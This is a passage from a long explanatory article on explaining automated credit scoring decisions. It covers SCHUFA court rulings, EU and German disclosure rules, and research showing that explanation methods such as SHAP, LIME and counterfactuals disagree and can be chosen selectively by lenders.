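SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The higher regional court in Dresden had ruled for the claimants in October 2025. According to Hubrig, it had required SCHUFA to disclose its weighting almost regardless of the circumstances. The federal judges set aside the parts of those rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. The Dresden court must now check whether each score actually determined an outcome, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the federal judges found too vague.

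For other refused applicants, the court's reasoning matters more than the outcome of the case. According to Hubrig, courts will now presume that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal if the bank refused the contract shortly after receiving the score. The customer no longer needs the bank's internal records to show this. She can ask SCHUFA which scores it sent and when, and compare the dates with her refusal letter.

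Hubrig objects that people get the fuller explanation only after they have suffered harm. Under the rulings, someone who wants to understand her score before she applies for a flat has no right to that explanation. This makes it harder to plan ahead. She can still ask what data SCHUFA stores about her and have a false entry corrected, but she can't find out in advance how much an entry would lower her score.

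The judges questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers and which no bank uses to make decisions. A person could therefore see one score but have a right to an explanation of a different one.

### The refused loan under both rulings

Neither ruling concerned two explanations that contradict each other, as they do for the imaginary loan model. Gradient times input gave the applicant's missed payments, debt and credit use scores of 8, 4 and 3, while integrated gradients gave them 2.67, 1.33 and 3. Credit use therefore ranked last under the first method and first under the second.

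On a strict reading of the CJEU's words, both lists fail because neither describes the procedure "actually applied". When the bank refused her, it squared her missed payments, multiplied the result by her debt and added three times her credit use, without calculating any slopes. The bank could state this formula in a sentence, using her own figures, and she would probably understand it. Nobody could write such a sentence for a model with hundreds of features and hundreds of decision trees.

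On a looser reading, "how" the bank used her data means how much each item counted. Both lists then seem to pass, and the ruling contains no test for choosing between them. If the bank follows the judges' suggestion about different data, it needs neither list. It can report that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, with half the debt or with a third of the credit use, but it must still choose which of these changes to mention.

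Under the German ruling, which is more specific, an explanation consists of a rating for each type of data and the weights used to combine the ratings. This suits a scorecard that adds up points, because those ratings and weights are how it calculates the score. Two honest bureaus with the same scorecard would therefore have to give the same explanation.

The loan formula has no fixed weight for missed payments. One fewer missed payment lowers the score by 3 points for this applicant, but by 6 for someone with the same number of missed payments and twice the debt. If a court insisted on weights, the bank would have to derive them with an attribution method, and different methods can give different weights.

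Grouping the features doesn't necessarily help. Under SCHUFA's data types, missed payments would probably count as past defaults, and debt and credit use would probably both count as credit use, which includes the volume of credit. The table therefore adds the attributions for debt and credit use together.

| Type of data | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Past defaults (missed payments) | 8 (53%) | 2.67 (38%) |
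| Credit use (debt and share of limit used) | 7 (47%) | 4.33 (62%) |

The two methods still give different answers about which data type mattered more. Grouping resolved the conflict earlier because it put missed payments and debt, the two features that interact, in the same group, but here they belong to different data types. A bureau could meet the German requirement with either column, unless the judges in Dresden or elsewhere ask how it calculated the weights.

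SCHUFA has since changed its model, introducing a new score on 17 March 2026, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026). Hubrig puts the number of criteria at twelve. If a score only adds points for twelve criteria, explanation methods have no interactions between criteria to divide, so they can disagree only about which comparison to use and how to treat related features. People may still find the score hard to follow. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) devoted a report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), to complaints about the new score's transparency.

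### Germany's new rule on scoring

A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the SCHUFA judgments. The German Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, contains the recommended text and the reasons for it. The section permits automated scoring under certain conditions and specifies what the producer of a score must disclose on request:

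- the personal data and criteria it used
- the weighting, relative to one another, of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- how informative this particular score is
- the scores it has produced and who received them

The new section's wording doesn't require that anyone has refused the person a contract. If courts read it that way, it would largely answer Hubrig's objection to the October rulings. But courts have had the section for only two weeks, so it is still uncertain how they will read it.

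The duty to disclose weights has the same weakness as the German ruling, because the text doesn't define "influence". It also doesn't specify whether the weights should describe the scoring system in general or one person's score. These weights can differ even when the score is a plain sum.

The third item on the list is unusual because it concerns the quality of the estimate, which an attribution leaves out. The committee suggests reporting a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who don't. It equals twice the probability that a defaulter gets a worse score than a non-defaulter, minus 1. For XGBoost, the best model in FinRegLab's credit study, that probability was 87%, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.74.

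Few applicants would know what to do with that number. It also describes the scoring system's performance across everyone, so an applicant can't use it to judge whether her own score is reliable. The committee's other suggestion, to compare her score with those of other parts of the population, is easier to understand, but it shows only her relative position.

The section also bans scores from using age, sex, name, addresses, social media data and payments into and out of bank accounts, among other data. SCHUFA's older data types included date of birth, gender and, in some cases, address data. The ban makes the choice of explanation method more important, because the version of SHAP that keeps correlations can give importance to an address the model never used. A regulator might then wrongly suspect a breach.

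The AfD, a party in parliament, argued that the bans would achieve little because the GDPR allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, which borrowers would give to get better terms. The governing Christian Democrats defended the new rules mainly because they would give banks more legal certainty.

Under § 37a a person can also contest a decision based on a score, state her point of view and have a human decide. The committee estimated that there would be 20,000 such objections a year. It assumed that 5% of 8 million annual requests for information would produce a report that wasn't wholly positive, and that 5% of the people who received one would object. It allowed 15 minutes for each objection, including collecting the data and drafting a reply.

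An employee can probably correct a debt recorded under the wrong name in 15 minutes, but that isn't enough time to examine whether the model treated an unusual applicant sensibly. The estimate is only for calculating costs and doesn't limit how long anyone may spend, but it suggests the committee expected simple disputes. The committee also expected no increase in requests for explanations, because companies said they already handled them. SCHUFA had answered the four claimants in 2023, but they sued because they found the answers inadequate.

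### What lenders and users of AI must explain

The bureau knows how it produced the score, but not necessarily how the lender used it. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, fills this gap by placing duties on the lender. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

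This right applies even when a computer didn't decide alone, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It is also easier for the applicant to use, because she doesn't have to prove that a bureau's score was decisive. But it covers only credit, and the directive doesn't treat an ordinary monthly payment for a continuing service as credit, so it probably wouldn't have helped CK.

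Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants and decide on public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

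A job-seeker whose counsellor had followed an algorithm's recommendation could use this right even though a person made the final decision. Knowing the system's role could help her argue that nobody really considered her case, if counsellors are free to overrule the algorithm but almost never do. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is as open to interpretation as "principal reasons" in American law. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

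It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal applied the delay to the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain those duties, but not to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

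Even so, people may not yet be able to rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the delayed sections include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system has that status until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. The bank's argument seems to fit the wording better, but for credit the dispute matters little in practice because the GDPR and the directive already apply.

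| Source of the right | Who must explain | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | whoever made the automated decision, including a bureau whose score was decisive | which data were used and how, and the procedure and principles actually applied |
| GDPR, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies it to SCHUFA | the bureau, if its score was decisive | how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings |
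| § 37a of Germany's data protection act | the producer of the score | data, criteria, main weights, how informative the score is, recipients |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | the lender | logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation that uses the system | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Whether the law should name a method

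None of these rules specifies an explanation method. This can reasonably be defended, because the same wording has to cover a €10 phone contract and a mortgage, and a scorecard as well as a model with thousands of trees. If a legislature had prescribed Shapley values, for example, it would also have had to choose a comparison group and decide how to treat correlated features. Researchers disagree about those choices, and the legislature would have written them into law. Some lenders would then have had to report numbers that suited their models badly.

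If two lists with opposite orders both satisfy the law, an applicant can't win by showing that another method would have given a different list. She can complain that an explanation is unintelligible or that it names data the model never used, but it is much harder for her to complain that it put the wrong item first.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this disagreement, without naming a method, by requiring companies to say how the score would have changed if an entry had been different. The CJEU came close to this with its suggestion about different data, but left national courts to decide when such an answer is enough. A company that has to disclose weights must instead say how important each entry was, which can lead to the same disagreement.

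A more basic objection is that an explanation doesn't justify the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK exactly which entries counted against her and how changing them would have altered the result, she could have corrected any false ones. But if every entry was true, she would still have needed evidence that people with her record fail to pay €10 a month, and that evidence comes from other customers' payment histories. Of the rules in the table, only § 37a explicitly requires information about how well a score predicts, and she couldn't learn much about customers like herself from a Gini coefficient for the whole population.

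## When the decision-maker chooses the explanation

European and US law lets lenders choose their explanation method, so a bank that refuses an applicant also chooses how to explain the refusal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for holding the bank to account.

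A situation is cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers look for a fault in their own model, and adversarial if their interests conflict. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant wants reasons that would expose a mistake or discrimination, while the bank expects her to use its reasons against it. The bank therefore gains most from an explanation that gives her nothing to dispute.

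An explanation can help her contest the refusal only if it is true. But a complicated model has no single true ranking of reasons, as the conflicting lists for the imaginary loan showed, so the bank can, without lying, choose among several rankings that experts would accept. It has a strong incentive to choose the most convenient one, and an outsider can't prove that another was right.

Bordt and colleagues compare this with how people come to trust a human expert. Someone who consults the same expert for years can test the expert's explanations against later events, and will stop trusting the expert if the explanations turn out to be wrong. Most applicants get one explanation from a bank and can't test it, so the bank risks little by giving a misleading one.

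### What the bank controls

The bank controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. To show the method's effect, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained one person's prediction in four ways. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. Settings such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the distance measure in a counterfactual search also affect the explanation.

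SHAP compares a person with the people in its reference data. In an invented example with two groups, which could be men and women, the researchers explained the same person's result twice, first using only that person's group as reference data and then using everybody. Nearly all the importance moved from one feature to the other. A bank could hide discrimination by comparing a refused woman only with other women, just as a baseline with the applicant's own age would hide the effect of her age.

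The type of model can affect the explanation even when it hardly changes the predictions. On records of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94% of the test cases and were about equally accurate, at 71% and 74%. Yet their SHAP explanations differed for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. One reason is that many explanation methods run the model on unlikely combinations of features, and two models that agree on real people can disagree on these.

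A more worrying test used breast cancer data. A model trained on the correct diagnoses was 96% accurate, while one trained on random diagnoses, from which it could learn nothing useful, was 36% accurate. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. An applicant who gets a sensible-looking list therefore can't conclude from it that the bank's model has learned anything about borrowers.

Other researchers have shown that a provider can also manipulate explanations, but the argument here relies only on ordinary choices that the bank could defend. The experiments, mostly single cases from small public datasets, show that such choices exist. They don't show how often a bank could find an explanation that suits it, or that any bank has looked for one.

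### Three true statements about one refusal

Counterfactuals might seem to leave less room for choice, because anyone with access to the model can check whether one is true. But many can be true at once. The applicant in the loan example scored 7 under the formula m²d + 3u and needed 5 or less. Any of these changes would have got her the loan:

| Change | New score | Reason it suggests |
|---|---|---|
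| One missed payment instead of two | 1² × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 | a poor payment record |
| Debt of half a year's income instead of a whole year's | 2² × ½ + 3 × 1 = 5 | too much debt |
| A third of the credit limit in use instead of all of it | 2² × 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 5 | heavy use of credit |

A bank that wanted to end the correspondence might mention only the missed payments, which she can't undo and can't dispute if the record is right. A bank that wanted to seem helpful might mention her credit use, the factor she could change fastest.

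The bank could promise to report the smallest change, but it would still have to choose how to measure size. Each of the three statements describes a change to one feature, so they tie if the bank counts features. If it measures straight-line distance, the closest alternative is none of the three, but a change to both debt and credit use. Lowering debt by 0.32 years of income and credit use by 0.24 of the limit brings the score to exactly 5. The distance is √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for changing debt alone. If the bank recorded debt in months of income instead of years, the closest alternative would lower credit use from 100% to about 34% and debt by only 0.07 months of income. The applicant would then hear almost entirely about her credit use, although the bank's decisions about everyone would stay the same.

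Choosing between true statements can also hide discrimination. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but so is the shorter statement that she would have got it if she had been a man.

### How much choice ten search methods offer

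Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom a provider gets just by choosing the explanation method. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. For each model, they explained 200 predictions with each of twelve methods (ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and anchors), producing 192,000 explanations. For each prediction, they counted the features that at least one method left out and those that at least one method included. The table gives the averages, with ranges where the two kinds of model differed.

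| Methods available to the provider | Features it could leave out | Features it could bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Four that aim only for small changes | 97–98% | 36–37% |
| Six that also aim for realistic cases | 98–99% | 58–59% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% | 62–63% |
| All ten, SHAP and anchors | 99.8–99.9% | 73–74% |

A provider could therefore keep almost any single feature out of an explanation, partly because counterfactuals are short. The most concise method changed about 15% of the features on average, so it left out the other 85% without anyone trying to hide them. A bank that wanted to hide sex, marital status and postcode together would need one explanation that omitted all three. The study looked at one feature at a time, so it didn't measure how often such an explanation existed.

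The last column is better evidence of real freedom, though long explanations inflate its figures. One method, GeCo, changed about 74% of the features on average, too many for a bank to put in a letter. With only the four methods that aim for small changes, a provider could still bring in more than a third of the features. With all ten methods, the share ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets. It hardly depended on which of the two models made the predictions.

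Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may disagree more than attributions do, because Krishna and colleagues had reported complete agreement among attributions on the top seven features. But the COMPAS data have only seven features, so any two lists of seven had to match. Brughmans and colleagues argue more convincingly that an attribution gives every feature a number, so a suspicious reader can look for sensitive features, while a counterfactual omits most of them. But attributions lose this advantage when a lender cuts them down to four reasons for a denial letter.

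### Different models, same decision

A bank also affects its explanations when it chooses what kind of model to train. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five models, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, on 24 datasets. The study included only cases in which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68% of the test cases, and ranked the features by their SHAP values.

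Of 93,510 comparisons between two models' rankings, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models' top three features differed in at least one place. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high risk, XGBoost typically put prior convictions first and logistic regression put age first.

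A second experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. This is plausible because a tree can represent an interaction between, say, education and experience, while a linear model has to spread the interaction's effect over separate features. But two neural networks disagreed almost as often as models of different types, which Thackshanaramana acknowledges as a limitation.

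Some other evidence is weaker than it first appears. In a controlled test, the explanations of two XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed matched perfectly, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. XGBoost draws no random samples in its default settings, so changing the seed may have produced the same model twice.

The main comparison also used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can treat correlated features differently. When the study applied LIME to all the models, on five datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but some of the original gap may have come from the SHAP software. The type of model probably matters, but less than one would conclude from the SHAP figures alone.

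A bank can't switch models for each letter, so choosing the model gives it less control over a particular applicant's explanation than choosing the explanation method does. It could still prefer the model whose explanations will raise fewer questions. On the census data, sex was consistently among the top three features for logistic regression, while marital status, relationship and occupation ranked high for XGBoost. An auditor who looked only for sex would suspect the logistic regression model but not the XGBoost model, even though a relationship entry such as "wife" also reveals a person's sex.

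### Restricting or disclosing the choice

A regulator could require every lender to use the same method with the same settings. A bank could then no longer run several methods on an applicant's case and send her the most convenient result. Bordt and colleagues object that the bank would still choose the model and the reference data. In their experiment on German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant with a tree-based model also worked with logistic regression, although the two models were about equally accurate (76% and 74%). On the breast cancer data, they found many single-feature changes that reversed a linear model's prediction, but none that reversed a random forest's.

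The regulator could also fix the reference group, for example as applicants who only just qualified. The bank could then change its explanations only by changing the model itself, which could make the model less accurate. This would restrict the bank, but the required method still wouldn't suit every applicant's question.

Brughmans and colleagues prefer disclosure. The bank would document how it chose its data, model, settings and explanation method, and a third party would judge whether it had considered applicants' interests. The weakness is that the bank writes the documents. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* finds that even an auditor who knows the full stated procedure often can't detect selection. The bank may have tried alternatives that it doesn't mention, and random variation between runs can be larger than the effect of deliberate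 selection. The paper therefore favors standard procedures and reproducible results over trying to detect selection afterwards.

If the bank had to deposit its procedure before anyone applied, it couldn't fit the procedure to a result it had already seen. But an examiner with the source code and training data would still have trouble arguing that an accurate model was the wrong one to train.

### Giving several explanations

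*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an influential early proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, suggested that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the closest one. One sentence could include all three changes for the imaginary loan, but Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. Nobody would read them all, and Brughmans and colleagues warn that the full list could reveal too much of the model to competitors. The bank could show only five, but it would then be choosing the explanation again.

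A rule could instead determine which explanations the bank gives. For example, the bank might have to report, for every feature, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision on its own. The list would have at most one entry per feature, and the bank couldn't omit an awkward one such as sex. However, the rule would miss decisions that only a combination of changes can reverse, as with the random forest on the breast cancer data.

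Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* describes a doctoral project that combines counterfactual explanations from several methods into one. On five health and finance datasets, one version reduced disagreement without requiring more changes to the input or larger ones. The results are preliminary, and the provider would still choose which methods to combine.

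### Letting an outsider question the model

Bordt and colleagues would rather have an independent examiner test the model directly. For example, the examiner could enter two invented applicants who differ only in sex and compare the decisions. They argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the bank's explanations, because even a basic check of whether an explanation fits the model requires the same access.

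The examiner must be able to choose the test cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied what outsiders can do when they can't choose them, such as refused applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received. An explanation such as LIME's describes the model only near one applicant, so checking it takes decisions about several people who closely resemble her. If the model uses many features, such people are rare. Even if resembling her meant only being in the same half of the population on each of 20 unrelated features, about one person in a million would qualify.

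Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as these neighbourhoods get smaller, and conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations of typical models with many features. Their framework covers LIME, gradients and anchors, but not SHAP. They also point out that an explanation can pass the check by matching all the nearby decisions and still mislead in some other way.

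*XAudit* (2022) partly defends explanations. In its experiments, they considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases were much less encouraging. But the paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, so an auditor who distrusts the bank can't count on needing fewer queries.

Direct testing has limits too. Researchers don't yet know which legal requirements an examiner can verify through queries alone, and thorough testing takes money and staff. If the examiner found that the model treats men and women alike, a woman refused by the bank still wouldn't know why. To find out why, the examiner would have to run altered versions of her file, and she would still need an explanation of the results.

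### Using a model people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, so she expected that at least one would usually be simple. A bank that can choose its explanations by choosing among such models may therefore also be able to find one that needs no post hoc explanation.

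Later evidence suggests that the loss in accuracy is often small but not always zero. Across the 24 datasets in Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average, and the tree-based models 81.8% to 82.7%. Logistic regression therefore made 26 to 35 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, and in lending some of these would mean refusing people who would have repaid. But logistic regression is only one kind of readable model, and a rather rigid one, and the study used default settings throughout, so these figures don't show how well the best readable model would do.

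The gap was larger in FinRegLab's credit study, but XGBoost also had many more features than the logistic regression, so readability alone can't explain the gap.

A readable model doesn't remove every choice either. The loan formula fits on one line and still produced conflicting lists, and one scorecard produced three different denial letters. The applicant avoids this problem only if the bank gives her the model and her own figures so that she can redo the calculation. Banks have commercial reasons to refuse, and a formula with dozens of features would be hard for most people to use. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this between parties with opposing interests.

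In their view, a society that wants to leave the bank no discretion at all has to forbid complicated models. Otherwise, whether to allow one should depend on how well outsiders can examine it.

### When both sides want the same thing

The bank's freedom to choose the explanation would be harmless, and sometimes useful, if the bank shared the applicant's interests. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it and wants its explanations to help them. Engineers looking for a fault can run several methods and check each result against the model. Even 100 counterfactuals could help an adviser and an applicant find a realistic plan.

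An explanation can be incomplete even when everyone involved shares the same interests. If smoking caused a patient's illness but the records contain only age and blood pressure, an explanation may name age, however honest everyone is. The participants in Krishna and colleagues' study had no evident reason to prefer a misleading explanation, yet many chose between conflicting ones by intuition.

A bank also has reasons both to cooperate with an applicant it has refused and to work against her. It loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to help her find a false entry in her file. It has much less reason to help her discover that its model discriminates, because other refused applicants could then sue as well.

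## What lay people understand and whether they can contest

An applicant can misunderstand a bank's explanation even if the bank is honest and the explanation is accurate. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from the previous five years. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

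### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can misunderstand an explanation by drawing conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happened among 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half worked with a decision tree and half with a logistic regression. Both models are readable and the explanations matched them exactly, so neither conflicting methods nor poor approximations could have caused any misunderstanding.

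Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. One was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation. The others were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, and a counterfactual. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart showed how much each feature mattered but not the direction of its effect, so nobody could tell from it whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

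| Explanation | Correct about the statement it settled | Correct that it didn't settle the other |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | roughly 25% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | roughly 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | roughly 25% |

The three rough figures follow from the coefficients in the study's statistical analysis. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so with every explanation except the counterfactual, people did worse than chance at recognizing what they couldn't know.

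For the bar chart and the model itself, participants who wrongly thought the explanation was enough to tell whether the statement was true were more confident than those who saw that it wasn't. Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a quiz question to have an answer, but this greater confidence would be surprising if they had only been guessing.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand also mislead them most. The map and the bar chart were easier to understand than the counterfactual, and they misled people more. But people understood the model itself least well and still read too much into it, so making an explanation harder to understand doesn't prevent this.

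A refused loan applicant could easily make the same mistakes, such as assuming that the feature in a counterfactual was the main reason for the refusal. The results for the model itself are also a reason not to give applicants a readable model to work through alone, though an adviser could work through it for them.

Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to cover what it leaves out. They also cite an earlier experiment by Bove and others in which people understood more when they received several counterfactual examples. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what purpose the system serves and how an organisation uses it, as well as how the model works.

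### Explanations that change trust more than judgement

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people recognize when a model was wrong. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 139 people, many of them from a university (*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2024). Participants saw a photograph, the correct name of the object in it and one explanation of a network's answer, but not the answer itself. They judged whether the network was right, which it was in half of the cases.

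Five of the six methods highlighted parts of the photograph. One of these, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network's layers to divide the output among the pixels. The sixth method showed how confident the network was in its top three answers.

| Method | Thought the network was right when it was | Thought the network was right when it was wrong | Correct judgements overall |
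|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 36% | 70% |
| GradCAM | 78% | 58% | 60% |
| LRP | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| SHAP | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 53% |

Participants thought the network was right in 68% of all cases with GradCAM but in only 28% with SHAP. Yet they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 60% and 56%. The choice of method affected how much people trusted the network far more than how well they judged it. Some of the difference may come from the pictures, which were not the same for every method. The results also may not apply to loans, where the person knows the decision but not the correct answer.

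Simply stating the network's confidence helped more than any of the highlighted pictures. A bank could similarly tell an applicant how close its decision was, although a model can be confident and wrong.

Nobody in this experiment saw two explanations of the same picture, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between explanations would have made people more careful. Krishna and colleagues did show people pairs of conflicting explanations, but their participants had technical training and often chose between them by intuition.

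Researchers can also raise trust deliberately with a misleading explanation. In a 2020 experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, a model used race and gender to make bail decisions, but the explanation named acceptable features such as previous time in jail. According to Labarta and colleagues, the 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model with this explanation than without it. If that figure compares percentages, at most about 10% of participants, or four people, could have trusted the model without the explanation. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but the experiment illustrates how a plausible explanation can hide the features a model actually uses.

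More recent research suggests that explanations can make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the averages on scales from 1 to 7:

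| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the increase in trust to people feeling that the process was fair and, above all, that they were respected. This differs from the earlier studies reviewed by Rong and colleagues, which found that explanations didn't make systems seem fairer. This may be because a losing party cares more about respect than someone trying out software does.

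A court could welcome these results, since people who understand a correct ruling may not waste money on an appeal. But an explanation is harmful if it discourages people from appealing a wrong ruling. The press release doesn't mention any comparison between correct and mistaken rulings, so we can't tell whether the appeals that the explanations discouraged were against correct rulings. Participants also had no money or freedom at stake, and even those who received an explanation leaned slightly towards appealing.

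### An error somewhere nearby

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs a reason to think it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations can't give her one, even if she understands them perfectly. At most, they say, these explanations can show that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar to her.

Their argument again compares p(x), the true probability of repayment for someone with her features, with the model's estimate, p̂. They distinguish four claims she might make:

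- **Normative contestability:** she would in fact have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability:** p(x) is above the bank's threshold, so the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standard.
- **Somewhere contestability:** the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about at least one possible applicant within a small distance ε of her.
- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** p̂ differs from p for at least one possible applicant within that distance.

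If the bank's file is accurate and a refusal is epistemically wrong, the two weaker claims are also true. But neither of them implies that the refusal was wrong. The last claim is barely a criticism, because almost every model is inaccurate somewhere.

People usually judge an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues match three such rules with three kinds of explanation:

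| Explanation | Rule of thumb it may contradict | What the contradiction proves, if the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | people who are almost identical should get the same decision | a decision nearby is wrong |
| LIME | more income should not lower anyone's chances | a probability estimate nearby is wrong |
| Anchor | certain facts are enough to justify a loan | a decision nearby is wrong |

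The last two results also hold only under certain conditions, such as a close enough fit between LIME's simple formula and the model. The rules themselves can fail. For example, a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

An example adapted from the paper shows why the contradiction doesn't settle the applicant's own case. Suppose a single feature x runs from 0 to 1 and the true probability of repayment equals x. The bank lends when its estimate is above 0.5, but its model is badly wrong. It estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves only people in the middle. Two refused applicants each receive a counterfactual:

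| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Her value of x, and true probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Model's estimate for her | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual that gets the loan | x = 0.26 | x = 0.74 |
| Model's estimate for the counterfactual | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| True probability for the counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Which decision is wrong | the approval at 0.26 | her refusal |

Both women can argue that a difference of 0.06 is too small to justify a different decision, and both are right that the model made a mistake. But in the first case, the mistake is that the bank would have lent to the other person. Only the second woman was wrongly refused, and she can't prove it with the counterfactual because she doesn't know the true probabilities.

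The paper also finds a contradiction in a model trained on German credit data. The model refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more should help, but the bank could answer that approving the larger loan would have been the mistake. The model was a decision tree with no depth limit, and it classified 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good borrowers. The contradiction was a good reason to distrust the model, but it didn't prove that the applicant deserved a loan.

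### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

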